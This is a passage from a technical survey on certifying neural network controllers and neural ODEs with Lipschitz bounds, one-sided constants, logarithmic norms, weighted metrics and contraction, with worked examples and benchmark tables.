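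This estimate is not an upper bound. Zhang, Ruan and Xu state that their verification is sound at every iteration, but the proof requires $l_i$ to be at least the true constant on the piece. For $\varphi(x) = x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, $\varphi$ equals 1 at both ends, so the observed slope is 0 and $R = 1$. The search stops immediately and reports a minimum of 1, although the true minimum is 0. A few extra starting samples would fix this example, but no finite number of samples can rule out a narrow dip between them.

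For six cases, Zhang, Ruan and Xu list the area of the computed reachable set and the area covered by a grid search with 1,000 points. Dividing the first by the second gives the following ratios:

| Benchmark and controller | DeepNNC | Verisig 2.0 | Verisig | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sigmoid | 25.6 | 69 | not available | 479 |
| 2, sigmoid | 2.10 | 9.1 | 22 | 20 |
| 5, sigmoid | 2.03 | 2.13 | 4.9 | 57 |
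| 5, tanh | 2.69 | 2.98 | 7.2 | 61 |
| 6, sigmoid | 1.76 | 1.85 | 5.2 | 40 |
| 6, tanh | 1.83 | 1.98 | 5.6 | 51 |

Zhang, Ruan and Xu describe DeepNNC's areas as slightly larger than those of the grid search, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 25.6. The ratios compare areas and do not measure the looseness of a Lipschitz constant. A ratio of 4 corresponds to a factor of 2 in each direction. A box around a thin diagonal set has a much larger area than the set, even if both coordinate ranges are exact. The grid search may also miss part of the true set.

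The other three tools represent the closed loop as polynomials with worst-case error bounds, or as an equivalent system without a network. They aim to compute guaranteed enclosures, so DeepNNC's smaller sets have a weaker guarantee. DeepNNC was much faster, taking 0.4 to 3.7 seconds per case and running on average 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0.

That speed depends on having few uncertain coordinates. Zhang, Ruan and Xu studied an airplane with six uncertain coordinates and reduced the range of each from $[0, 1]$ to $[0.9, 1]$. With six coordinates, even ten simulations per coordinate make a million in total. They found the airplane unsafe. The quality of the Lipschitz estimate hardly matters for that result, because one simulated flight that leaves the safe range is enough to establish it.

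### A stability condition that is too strict

Even an exact Lipschitz constant for a neural network controller can be insufficient to prove stability. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) provides evidence of this for networks that imitate model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem and applies only the first planned input. The network is much faster to evaluate than the original controller, but the original's stability proof does not apply to it.

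An earlier method restores the proof if two numbers are small: the largest difference between the network's output and the original controller's, and the Lipschitz constant of that difference near the target state. Schwan and colleagues tried this on a double integrator, a plant whose state is a position and a velocity and whose input is an acceleration between $-1$ and 1. To prove convergence to the target, the method requires the largest difference to be below 0.0010 and the Lipschitz constant to be below 0.0436.

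None of the tested networks had a small enough error for the Lipschitz-based method to prove convergence to the target, and the Lipschitz constant was generally orders of magnitude above its threshold. For the larger networks, the method could still show that the state ends up near the target, which only requires an error below 0.1673. A direct check proved convergence to the target itself, even for some very small networks where the Lipschitz-based method could not show the weaker result. The direct check failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which Schwan and colleagues attribute to chance in training.

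If the plotted constants are exact, as mixed-integer programming allows for such networks, a tighter bound would not have helped, because the condition itself discards too much. For example, the original controller $u = -1.5x$ halves the state of the unstable plant $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u$ at every step. If the network learned $u = -2.2x$ instead, the difference between the two controllers would have Lipschitz constant 0.7. A proof by norms would fail, since it needs $0.5 + 0.7 < 1$. Yet the plant with the network follows $x_{k+1} = -0.2\,x_k$ and converges faster than with the original controller. The proof fails because the norm ignores the sign of the error, as it does with damping in a differential equation.

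The direct check avoids norms by using the objective that the original controller minimises. Let $J(x)$ be the optimal value of this objective when planning from state $x$. The check looks for a state $x$ where one step under the network fails to lower $J$ by at least a small multiple of $\|x\|^2$. If there is none, the system converges to the target from some neighbourhood of it. Binary variables encode which neurons and planning constraints are active, so the search becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program. Its worst-case solution time grows exponentially with the number of neurons and constraints. The method also requires a linear plant and a piecewise linear controller, so it does not apply to a nonlinear differential equation.

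Schwan and colleagues also verified a controller for an electronic power converter with two states. The network's control input differed from the original controller's by up to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the direct check still proved stability. They then used the network controller's Lipschitz constant $L$ to compute a region from which the state provably converges. They call this region very conservative based on a plot, and give no ratio of areas.

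A one-dimensional example shows how such a region shrinks. Suppose the input must stay between $-1$ and 1, and the controller is $-10x$ clipped to these limits, so it never violates them. But a calculation that uses only the Lipschitz constant $L = 10$ bounds the input's magnitude by $10\,|x|$, and can therefore accept only states with $|x| \le 0.1$.

They used no Lipschitz constant for a second converter controller. They designed the original controller to tolerate input disturbances of up to 0.1, then showed that a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons deviates from it by at most 0.073, so the design already covers the network's error. Close to the target, a linear controller takes over and completes the convergence.

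### Certified models of differential equations

When a network stands in for a differential equation, the first task is to bound its error. Mathiesen and colleagues do this by dividing the state space into boxes and enclosing the true right-hand side $f$ on each. They describe how to build the enclosure from a local Lipschitz constant and remark that this is conservative, but they do not measure by how much. Their main method uses the tangent at the centre $c$ of each box instead:

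$$f(x) = f(c) + J(c)(x - c) + \text{remainder}.$$

If $f$ has bounded second derivatives, the remainder is at most proportional to the square of the box's size. The Lipschitz enclosure keeps only $f(c)$, so its width is proportional to the box's size.

For $\sin(x)$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the local Lipschitz constant is 0.62, and the Lipschitz enclosure is a band of width 0.124. The enclosure around the tangent is only 0.0045 wide, about 28 times narrower. This ratio grows as the boxes shrink. Narrowing the Lipschitz enclosure by a factor of 100 requires boxes with sides 100 times shorter, while narrowing the tangent enclosure by the same factor requires sides only 10 times shorter. In three dimensions, the Lipschitz enclosure therefore needs a million times as many boxes, and the tangent enclosure a thousand times as many.

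Two of the benchmark equations that Mathiesen and colleagues used have no finite Lipschitz constant. One contains $\sqrt{x}$ on the interval from 0 to 1, so the Lipschitz enclosure does not exist on any box that touches zero. The tangent still gives an error bound there, because the curve of $\sqrt{x}$ lies below all its tangents and is farthest from a tangent at one end of the box. They certified a network for this equation with an error of at most 0.03 in 2.1 seconds.

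They also certified a seven-variable spacecraft model in 95 seconds, while dReal, a solver that reasons about the nonlinear equations directly, did not finish within an hour. When the function to enclose is a ReLU network, which has no second derivatives, they switch to linear bound propagation, which was much slower. Comparing a network of five layers with 1,024 neurons each to a compressed version with 128 neurons per layer took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes, for an error bound of 0.6.

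In one of their experiments, the network receives a starting state of a system with two state variables and predicts the next 50 steps. The exact solution is known. The method certified an error of at most 0.1 at every step for 99.03% of the starting region. It also found two starting states near a corner where the error exceeds 0.1, even though the network's mean squared error on test data was 0.002. Because the network predicts all 50 steps at once, the certificate does not require multiplying a Lipschitz constant from step to step.

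If the certified model describes only the right-hand side of the ODE, its error must still be propagated through time, and Grönwall's inequality again ignores the damping. The water tank follows $dx/dt = 1.5 - \sqrt{x}$ for levels between 0.1 and 10, and the larger network's error is at most 0.007. If a learned and a true solution start at the same level, the inequality allows them to differ by 12 after five units of time. But damping shrinks the distance between any two true solutions at a relative rate of at least 0.158, so the learned and true solutions never differ by more than $0.007/0.158$, or about 0.044, as long as both stay in the range.

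None of these experiments computes a local semidefinite bound for the flow map of a neural ODE, and neither do the tests in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, which cover random feedforward networks and digit classifiers. The recurrent networks on the tank data come closest, but they were trained under a constraint that made every step bring hidden states closer together. A neural ODE does not have this property unless it is built in.

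## Tighter certificates for dynamics: one-sided bounds, weighted norms and contraction

Grönwall's bound is the same whether two solutions move towards or away from each other. A one-sided Lipschitz constant distinguishes these cases, and it is negative when all solutions in a region approach each other.

### One-sided constants and logarithmic norms

The one-sided Lipschitz constant of $f$ on a region is the smallest number $c$ with

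$$\langle f(x) - f(y),\, x - y\rangle \le c\,\|x - y\|^2$$

for all $x$ and $y$ in the region, where the brackets denote the inner product. Let $d$ be the distance between two solutions of $dx/dt = f(x)$. Differentiating its square gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,d^2 = 2\,\langle f(x) - f(y),\, x - y\rangle \le 2c\,d^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d(T) \le e^{cT}d(0),$$

as long as both solutions stay in the region. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $c$ is at most the ordinary constant $L$, so this bound is never looser than Grönwall's. As *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out, $L$ cannot be negative but $c$ can.

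On a convex region, $c$ is the largest logarithmic norm of the Jacobian, where the logarithmic norm of a matrix $A$ is

$$\mu(A) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hA\| - 1}{h}.$$

The logarithmic norm $\mu(A)$ is the growth rate over one very short Euler step. Bounding $\|I + hA\|$ by $1 + h\|A\|$ with the triangle inequality would replace $\mu(A)$ with $\|A\|$, which cannot be negative. For the Euclidean norm, $\mu(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\tfrac12(A + A^\top)$. *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* (2017) lists similar formulas for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms and uses logarithmic norms to bound the Lipschitz constant of a flow.

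For $dx/dt = -2\tanh(x)$ on $[-2, 2]$, the slope of the right-hand side is highest at the two ends, where it is $-0.141$. The bound for $T = 1$ is therefore $e^{-0.141} = 0.868$. Here is how it compares with Grönwall's bound in this and two other examples from earlier sections:

| System | Grönwall | One-sided | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2\tanh(x)$ on $[-2, 2]$, $T = 1$ | 7.39 | 0.868 | 0.457 |
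| $-\sqrt{x}$ on $[0, 1]$, $T = 1$ | infinite | 0.607 | 0.5 |
| Stuart–Landau oscillator on the unit disc, one turn | 3.9 million | 535 | 535 |

The oscillator's bound is exact because solutions near the origin separate at rate 1. On the unit circle the logarithmic norm is 0, which matches the constant distance between neighbouring solutions there.

In the tanh example, the rest of the gap comes from keeping the range $[-2, 2]$ fixed. Recomputing $c$ continuously as the range shrinks replaces the exponent $cT$ with the integral of $c(t)$ and gives a bound of 0.457. This bound is exact because the solution that starts at 2 always has the weakest damping.

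One-sided constants also improve the error bound for learned models. If the learned right-hand side is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and both solutions start at the same point, their distance at time $T$ is at most $\varepsilon\,(e^{cT} - 1)/c$. When $c$ is negative, this is at most $\varepsilon/|c|$ for every $T$. For the learned tanh equation with an error of 0.01, the bound at $T = 5$ is 0.036, compared with Grönwall's bound of 110 and an actual distance of about 0.005.

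### The same program with another target

The semidefinite program behind Local-LipSDP can certify one-sided constants. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab proved that it works for any inequality of the form

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta f \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta f \end{bmatrix} \ge 0,$$

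where the user chooses the target matrix $Q$. A Lipschitz bound and a one-sided bound correspond to

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} \rho I & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{bmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} 2cI & -I \\ -I & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For one hidden layer with slopes between 0 and 1, the second choice leads to the LMI

$$\begin{bmatrix} -2cI & W^{0\top}T + W^1 \\ TW^0 + W^{1\top} & -2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

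The condition is linear in $c$ and the multipliers, so one can minimise $c$ directly. For $-2\tanh(x)$, this gives $c = 0$ with $T = 2$. Using the slope range $[0.071, 1]$ for the interval $[-2, 2]$ gives $c = -0.141$, the exact value on that interval.

The LMI above cannot give a negative $c$, because its constraints allow every neuron to have slope 0, which makes the right-hand side constant. A negative $c$ requires slopes bounded away from zero or a damping term outside the network.

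One-sided bounds also inherit the weakness of slope constraints. For example, suppose the unstable plant $dx/dt = x + u$ has the controller $u = -2x$, written with two ReLUs as $-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$. The true one-sided constant of the loop is $-1$. On any interval around zero, the program returns $+1$, the constant of the plant without control, because its constraints allow both neurons to be inactive at once.

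### Weighted norms

Some systems converge, but the Euclidean distance between two solutions grows at first. An example is the linear system

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix} x.$$

Both eigenvalues are $-1$, but a difference in the second coordinate strongly affects the first. The logarithmic norm is 4, so the one-sided bound for $T = 1$ is $e^4 \approx 54.6$, while the true Lipschitz constant is 3.72.

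Rescaling the second coordinate, with $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = 5x_2$, reduces the off-diagonal entry from 10 to 2 and the logarithmic norm to 0, so distances measured in $z$ never grow. A change in $x$ can be up to five times as large in $z$, so distances in the original units grow by at most a factor of 5.

For a scaling factor $s$, the bound is $s\,e^{(-1 + 5/s)T}$, which is smallest at $s = 5T$, so the best weights depend on the horizon $T$. With $s = 5$, the bound is 5 for every $T$. For $T = 10$, $s = 50$ gives 0.0062, and the true constant is 0.0045. The factor $s$ from converting between norms applies only once, whereas multiplying the constants of many time steps compounds their looseness.

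More generally, one can measure distance by $\sqrt{\Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x}$, where $P$ is a positive definite matrix, also called a metric. If $P = S^\top S$, this distance is the Euclidean length of $S\Delta x$, and *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (2023) gives the corresponding logarithmic norm of $A$ as the Euclidean logarithmic norm of $SAS^{-1}$. Converting back to Euclidean distance multiplies the bound by at most the square root of the ratio of $P$'s largest to its smallest eigenvalue.

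### Contraction and the search for a metric

A system is contracting with rate $r > 0$ if, in some fixed norm, the distance between any two of its solutions shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-rt}$. A one-sided Lipschitz constant of at most $-r$ in that norm guarantees this rate.

Consider a neural ODE with a linear part, $dx/dt = Ax + W^1\phi(W^0x + b^0) + b^1$, and slopes between 0 and 1. It is contracting with rate $r$ if some $P \succ 0$ and diagonal $T \succeq 0$ satisfy

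$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P + PA + 2rP & PW^1 + W^{0\top}T \\ W^{1\top}P + TW^0 & -2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

The product $rP$ makes the condition nonlinear if $r$ is also unknown. One therefore fixes $r$, searches for $P$ and $T$ with a semidefinite program, and uses bisection to find the largest $r$ that works. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) notes that for affine maps, a weighted $\ell_\infty$ norm needs only a linear program.

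If the slope ranges hold only on a region, one has to show that solutions stay there. Contraction helps when the region contains an equilibrium $x_*$, because solutions then cannot leave any ellipsoid $\{x : (x - x_*)^\top P(x - x_*) \le \beta\}$ that fits inside the region.

Searching over all $P$ can give much tighter certificates than choosing $P$ by a formula. Alvarez Loya and colleagues use a metric built from the eigenvectors of $A$ to prove that equations $du/dt = Au + g(u)$ are stable near a fixed point. For the 2-by-2 matrix above, their condition holds when the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is at most 0.025. A semidefinite search over $P$ proves stability for any constant below 0.099. This bound cannot be improved, because some linear $g$ with constant 0.099 destroys convergence.

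### An invariant set for a learned controller

Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab applied the idea to a feedback loop in discrete time. Their plant is

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}x_k + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{bmatrix}u_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 1,$$

which is unstable without control. A ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output imitates a model predictive controller, after training on 6,284 states.

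They looked for a matrix $P$ for which $V(x) = x^\top Px$ never increases from one step to the next. This condition is again an inequality between the network's input and output differences, but its target now includes the plant's matrices and $P$. The printed target omits the factor $A^\top$ from the mixed term $A^\top PB$, and an implementation needs to include it. For a box $|x_i| \le \varepsilon$, they computed the pre-activation ranges, fixed the slopes of the ReLUs that cannot switch, and solved for $P$. Using bisection, they found that $\varepsilon = 0.669$ was the largest half-width for which this worked. The largest ellipsoid $\{V \le \beta\}$ inside this box is invariant, so no solution that starts in it can leave.

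The box is small compared with the original problem, which allows states of up to 5 in each coordinate, although no controller can stop the second coordinate from growing once it exceeds 2.5. The result proves only that $V$ does not increase, which is not enough to prove convergence. It also assumes that the origin is an equilibrium, which requires the network's output there to be exactly 0.

Hashemi and colleagues' certificate proves more than they claim. They needed to compare each state only with the origin, but their theorem covers all pairs of states in the box. Two runs that start in the ellipsoid therefore never move apart in the metric $P$, and the conversion factor of $P$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the loop over any number of steps. Requiring the condition to hold for all pairs may also be one reason the box is small.

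### Deep networks in a feedback loop

A semidefinite program that includes the plant and every neuron becomes too large for deep networks. The usual alternative is a small-gain test, which replaces the network with a single Lipschitz constant and so treats even a stabilising controller as a source of instability.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, developed a method between the two. They describe the network, with input difference $\Delta\xi$ and output difference $\Delta w$, by

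$$\Delta\xi^\top Y_1\Delta\xi + 2\,\Delta\xi^\top Y_3\,\Delta w + \Delta w^\top Y_2\,\Delta w \le 0,$$

and let the optimiser choose the matrices. The small-gain test is the special case $Y_1 = -I$, $Y_3 = 0$ and $Y_2 = I/L^2$. The mixed term with $Y_3$ can express that the controller pushes against the state, just as the inner product does in a one-sided bound.

The method would be equivalent to the full program if it optimised all variables jointly. To save computation, it takes the multipliers of all layers but the last from a fast Lipschitz method such as ECLipsE. The remaining LMIs involve only the plant and the last two layers. The algorithm then alternates between updating the pair $(Y_2, Y_3)$ and updating $Y_1$, for up to ten rounds. A certificate may exist even if the algorithm does not find one.

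The result is a bound on the incremental $\ell_2$ gain, which is the Lipschitz constant of the map from disturbance sequences to output sequences, of any length, when two runs start from the same state. The most realistic test is a spacecraft docking model with four states. A tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a linear controller, and each thruster's strength may be off by 5%. The five-state plant in the table is synthetic, and its networks have 50 neurons per layer.

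| Loop | Full program | Method of Wang and colleagues | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |
| five states, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| five states, 100 layers | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| five states, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

The last two columns use the best Lipschitz method that could handle each network, which was LipDiff for the first three rows and a closed-form method for 5,000 layers. However, LipDiff had given useless bounds on the deep random networks in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*.

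The new method removes most of the gap between the small-gain test's bound and the full program's. Wang and colleagues report no lower bounds on the gain, so the looseness of the full program's bound is unknown. Their framework assumes a linear plant, treats any nonlinear part as a bounded uncertainty, and uses global slope ranges.

They also point out that comparing pairs of runs does not show whether any run settles down, because all runs may approach each other without converging to a point. In the loop $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + (-1)^k$, the distance between two runs halves at every step, but every run ends up alternating between $-2/3$ and $2/3$. If all runs approach each other and one converges to a point, the others converge to the same point.

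### Recurrent models that contract by construction

Instead of certifying a trained model, one can restrict training to models that satisfy the certificate. A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, updates its state by

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + B_1w_k + B_2u_k, \qquad w_k = \sigma(C_1x_k + D_{11}w_k + D_{12}u_k),$$

as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) describes. Here $u_k$ is the input and $\sigma$ the activation function. The vector $w_k$ appears on both sides, so the model has to solve an equation at every step. A single LMI ensures that this equation has a solution and that the model contracts.

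Enforcing an LMI during training is often intractable for large models, according to *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025). *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) avoids this by setting the matrix in the LMI to $X^\top X + \epsilon I$, which is positive definite for every $X$, and computing the weights from it. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust $X$ without constraints.

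The scalar model $x_{k+1} = ax_k$ is a simple example of a model that can be parametrized to contract whatever values training produces. Any positive definite 2-by-2 matrix with diagonal entries $p$ and $q$ and off-diagonal entry $b$ satisfies $b^2 < pq$, so setting $a = b/\sqrt{pq}$ always puts $a$ between $-1$ and 1, which makes the model contract.

*R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes the equation that RENs solve at each step. It connects a linear system to a deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Training and inference were up to ten times faster than with RENs, with similar performance on system identification, control and image classification. Both models are contracting, so the comparison does not show how much the contraction constraint reduces accuracy. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies RENs to flight control.

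### Stable ODE layers and their accuracy

Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, use differential equations that need no LMI at all:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -A^\top\sigma(Ax + b).$$

Let $\Delta z = A\Delta x$ be the difference in pre-activations and $\Delta a$ the difference in the neurons' outputs. Then

$$\langle \Delta f, \Delta x\rangle = -\langle A^\top\Delta a, \Delta x\rangle = -\langle \Delta a, \Delta z\rangle \le 0,$$

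because an increasing activation function never moves its output against its input. The one-sided constant is at most 0, so the flow map has Lipschitz constant at most 1 for every matrix $A$.

The numerical solver can break this guarantee if its steps are too long. With $A = 1$ and a neuron of slope 1, an Euler step of length 3 turns $x$ into $-2x$, doubling distances. For slopes of at most 1, Euler's method preserves the guarantee if $h\|A\|^2 \le 2$. Sherry and colleagues let the weights grow during training and split any step that would violate this condition into shorter ones.

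They tested the layers on CIFAR-10 photographs, against an ordinary residual network with and without training on attacked images:

| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable layers | 254,810 | 84.2% | 23.4% |
| residual network | 497,290 | 90.2% | 14.2% |
| residual network, trained on attacks | 497,290 | 90.1% | 30.4% |

The stable model lost six percentage points of accuracy without attack, which may be partly due to its having half as many parameters. Training on attacks gave better results on both measures, but it provides no proof, and its seven attack steps per update make training take about eight times as long. On image denoising, the stable layers matched an unconstrained network with nearly twice as many parameters. Repeatedly applying the denoiser to its own output converged with the stable layers but diverged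 with the unconstrained network.

These layers cannot represent every contracting system. Their Jacobian $-A^\top DA$, where $D$ contains the slopes, is symmetric, so solutions of a single such equation cannot spiral into an equilibrium as a damped pendulum's do.

De Marinis and colleagues study the less restricted form $dx/dt = \sigma(Ax + b)$, where the slope of $\sigma$ lies between $\alpha > 0$ and 1. The flow map's Lipschitz constant over one unit of time is at most $e^\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest logarithmic norm of $DA$ over all diagonal matrices $D$ with entries between $\alpha$ and 1. For a digit classifier trained without constraints, $\delta$ was about 4.65, which gives a bound of 104.6. The classifier's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 49.5% under attacks of size 0.06.

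*Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) treats the computation of $\delta$ as an eigenvalue optimisation problem. The logarithmic norm is convex in $D$, so its maximum occurs with every slope at $\alpha$ or 1, which leaves $2^d$ candidates for $d$ neurons. A search that misses the worst candidate returns too small a value, which is not a certificate. The LMI from the previous pages gives a valid upper bound.

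*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) stabilises a trained model by replacing $A$ with the closest matrix that has a chosen, smaller $\delta$. De Marinis and colleagues warn that requiring contraction can significantly reduce accuracy. They prove that the model can still approximate any continuous function if only the flow is constrained, because the linear layers before and after it can amplify the result. For the same reason, a contracting flow alone does not make the whole classifier robust. If the norms of those layers are also fixed, the model can no longer approximate every continuous function. For example, a model with Lipschitz constant 5 cannot closely approximate $10x$.

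### Where contraction fails

A system with two equilibria cannot contract globally, because the solutions resting at them stay the same distance apart. The equation $dx/dt = x - x^3$ has equilibria at $-1$, 0 and 1. On $[0.6, 1.4]$ its one-sided constant is $-0.08$, and solutions that start there stay there, so it contracts locally. On any interval around 0, the constant is at least 1 because neighbouring solutions near 0 separate at rate 1, so no valid certificate can give a smaller bound.

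In a chaotic system, typical neighbouring solutions separate exponentially, so the true Lipschitz constant of the flow map grows exponentially with time. A tighter method can bring the bound closer to this constant but not below it.

A fixed metric can also fail for a system whose perturbations stay bounded. The loop $x_{k+1} = -0.5x_k + 1.5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x_k)$ alternates between slopes of $-0.5$ and $-2$, so its true Lipschitz constant after ten steps is 1. Because the loop has only one state variable, rescaling it doesn't change the slopes, and every fixed metric gives a factor of 2 per step, or 1,024 after ten.

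A metric that depends on the state solves the problem. In this metric, distances on the negative side count double. A step from positive to negative halves the ordinary distance but doubles its weight, and the next step does the opposite, so the weighted distance never changes. Converting back to ordinary distance introduces a factor of 2, so the bound is 2 for any number of steps. Such a metric is harder to find for larger networks. It is an unknown function of the state, and the contraction condition must hold at every point, so the search is no longer a single LMI unless one restricts the form of the function.
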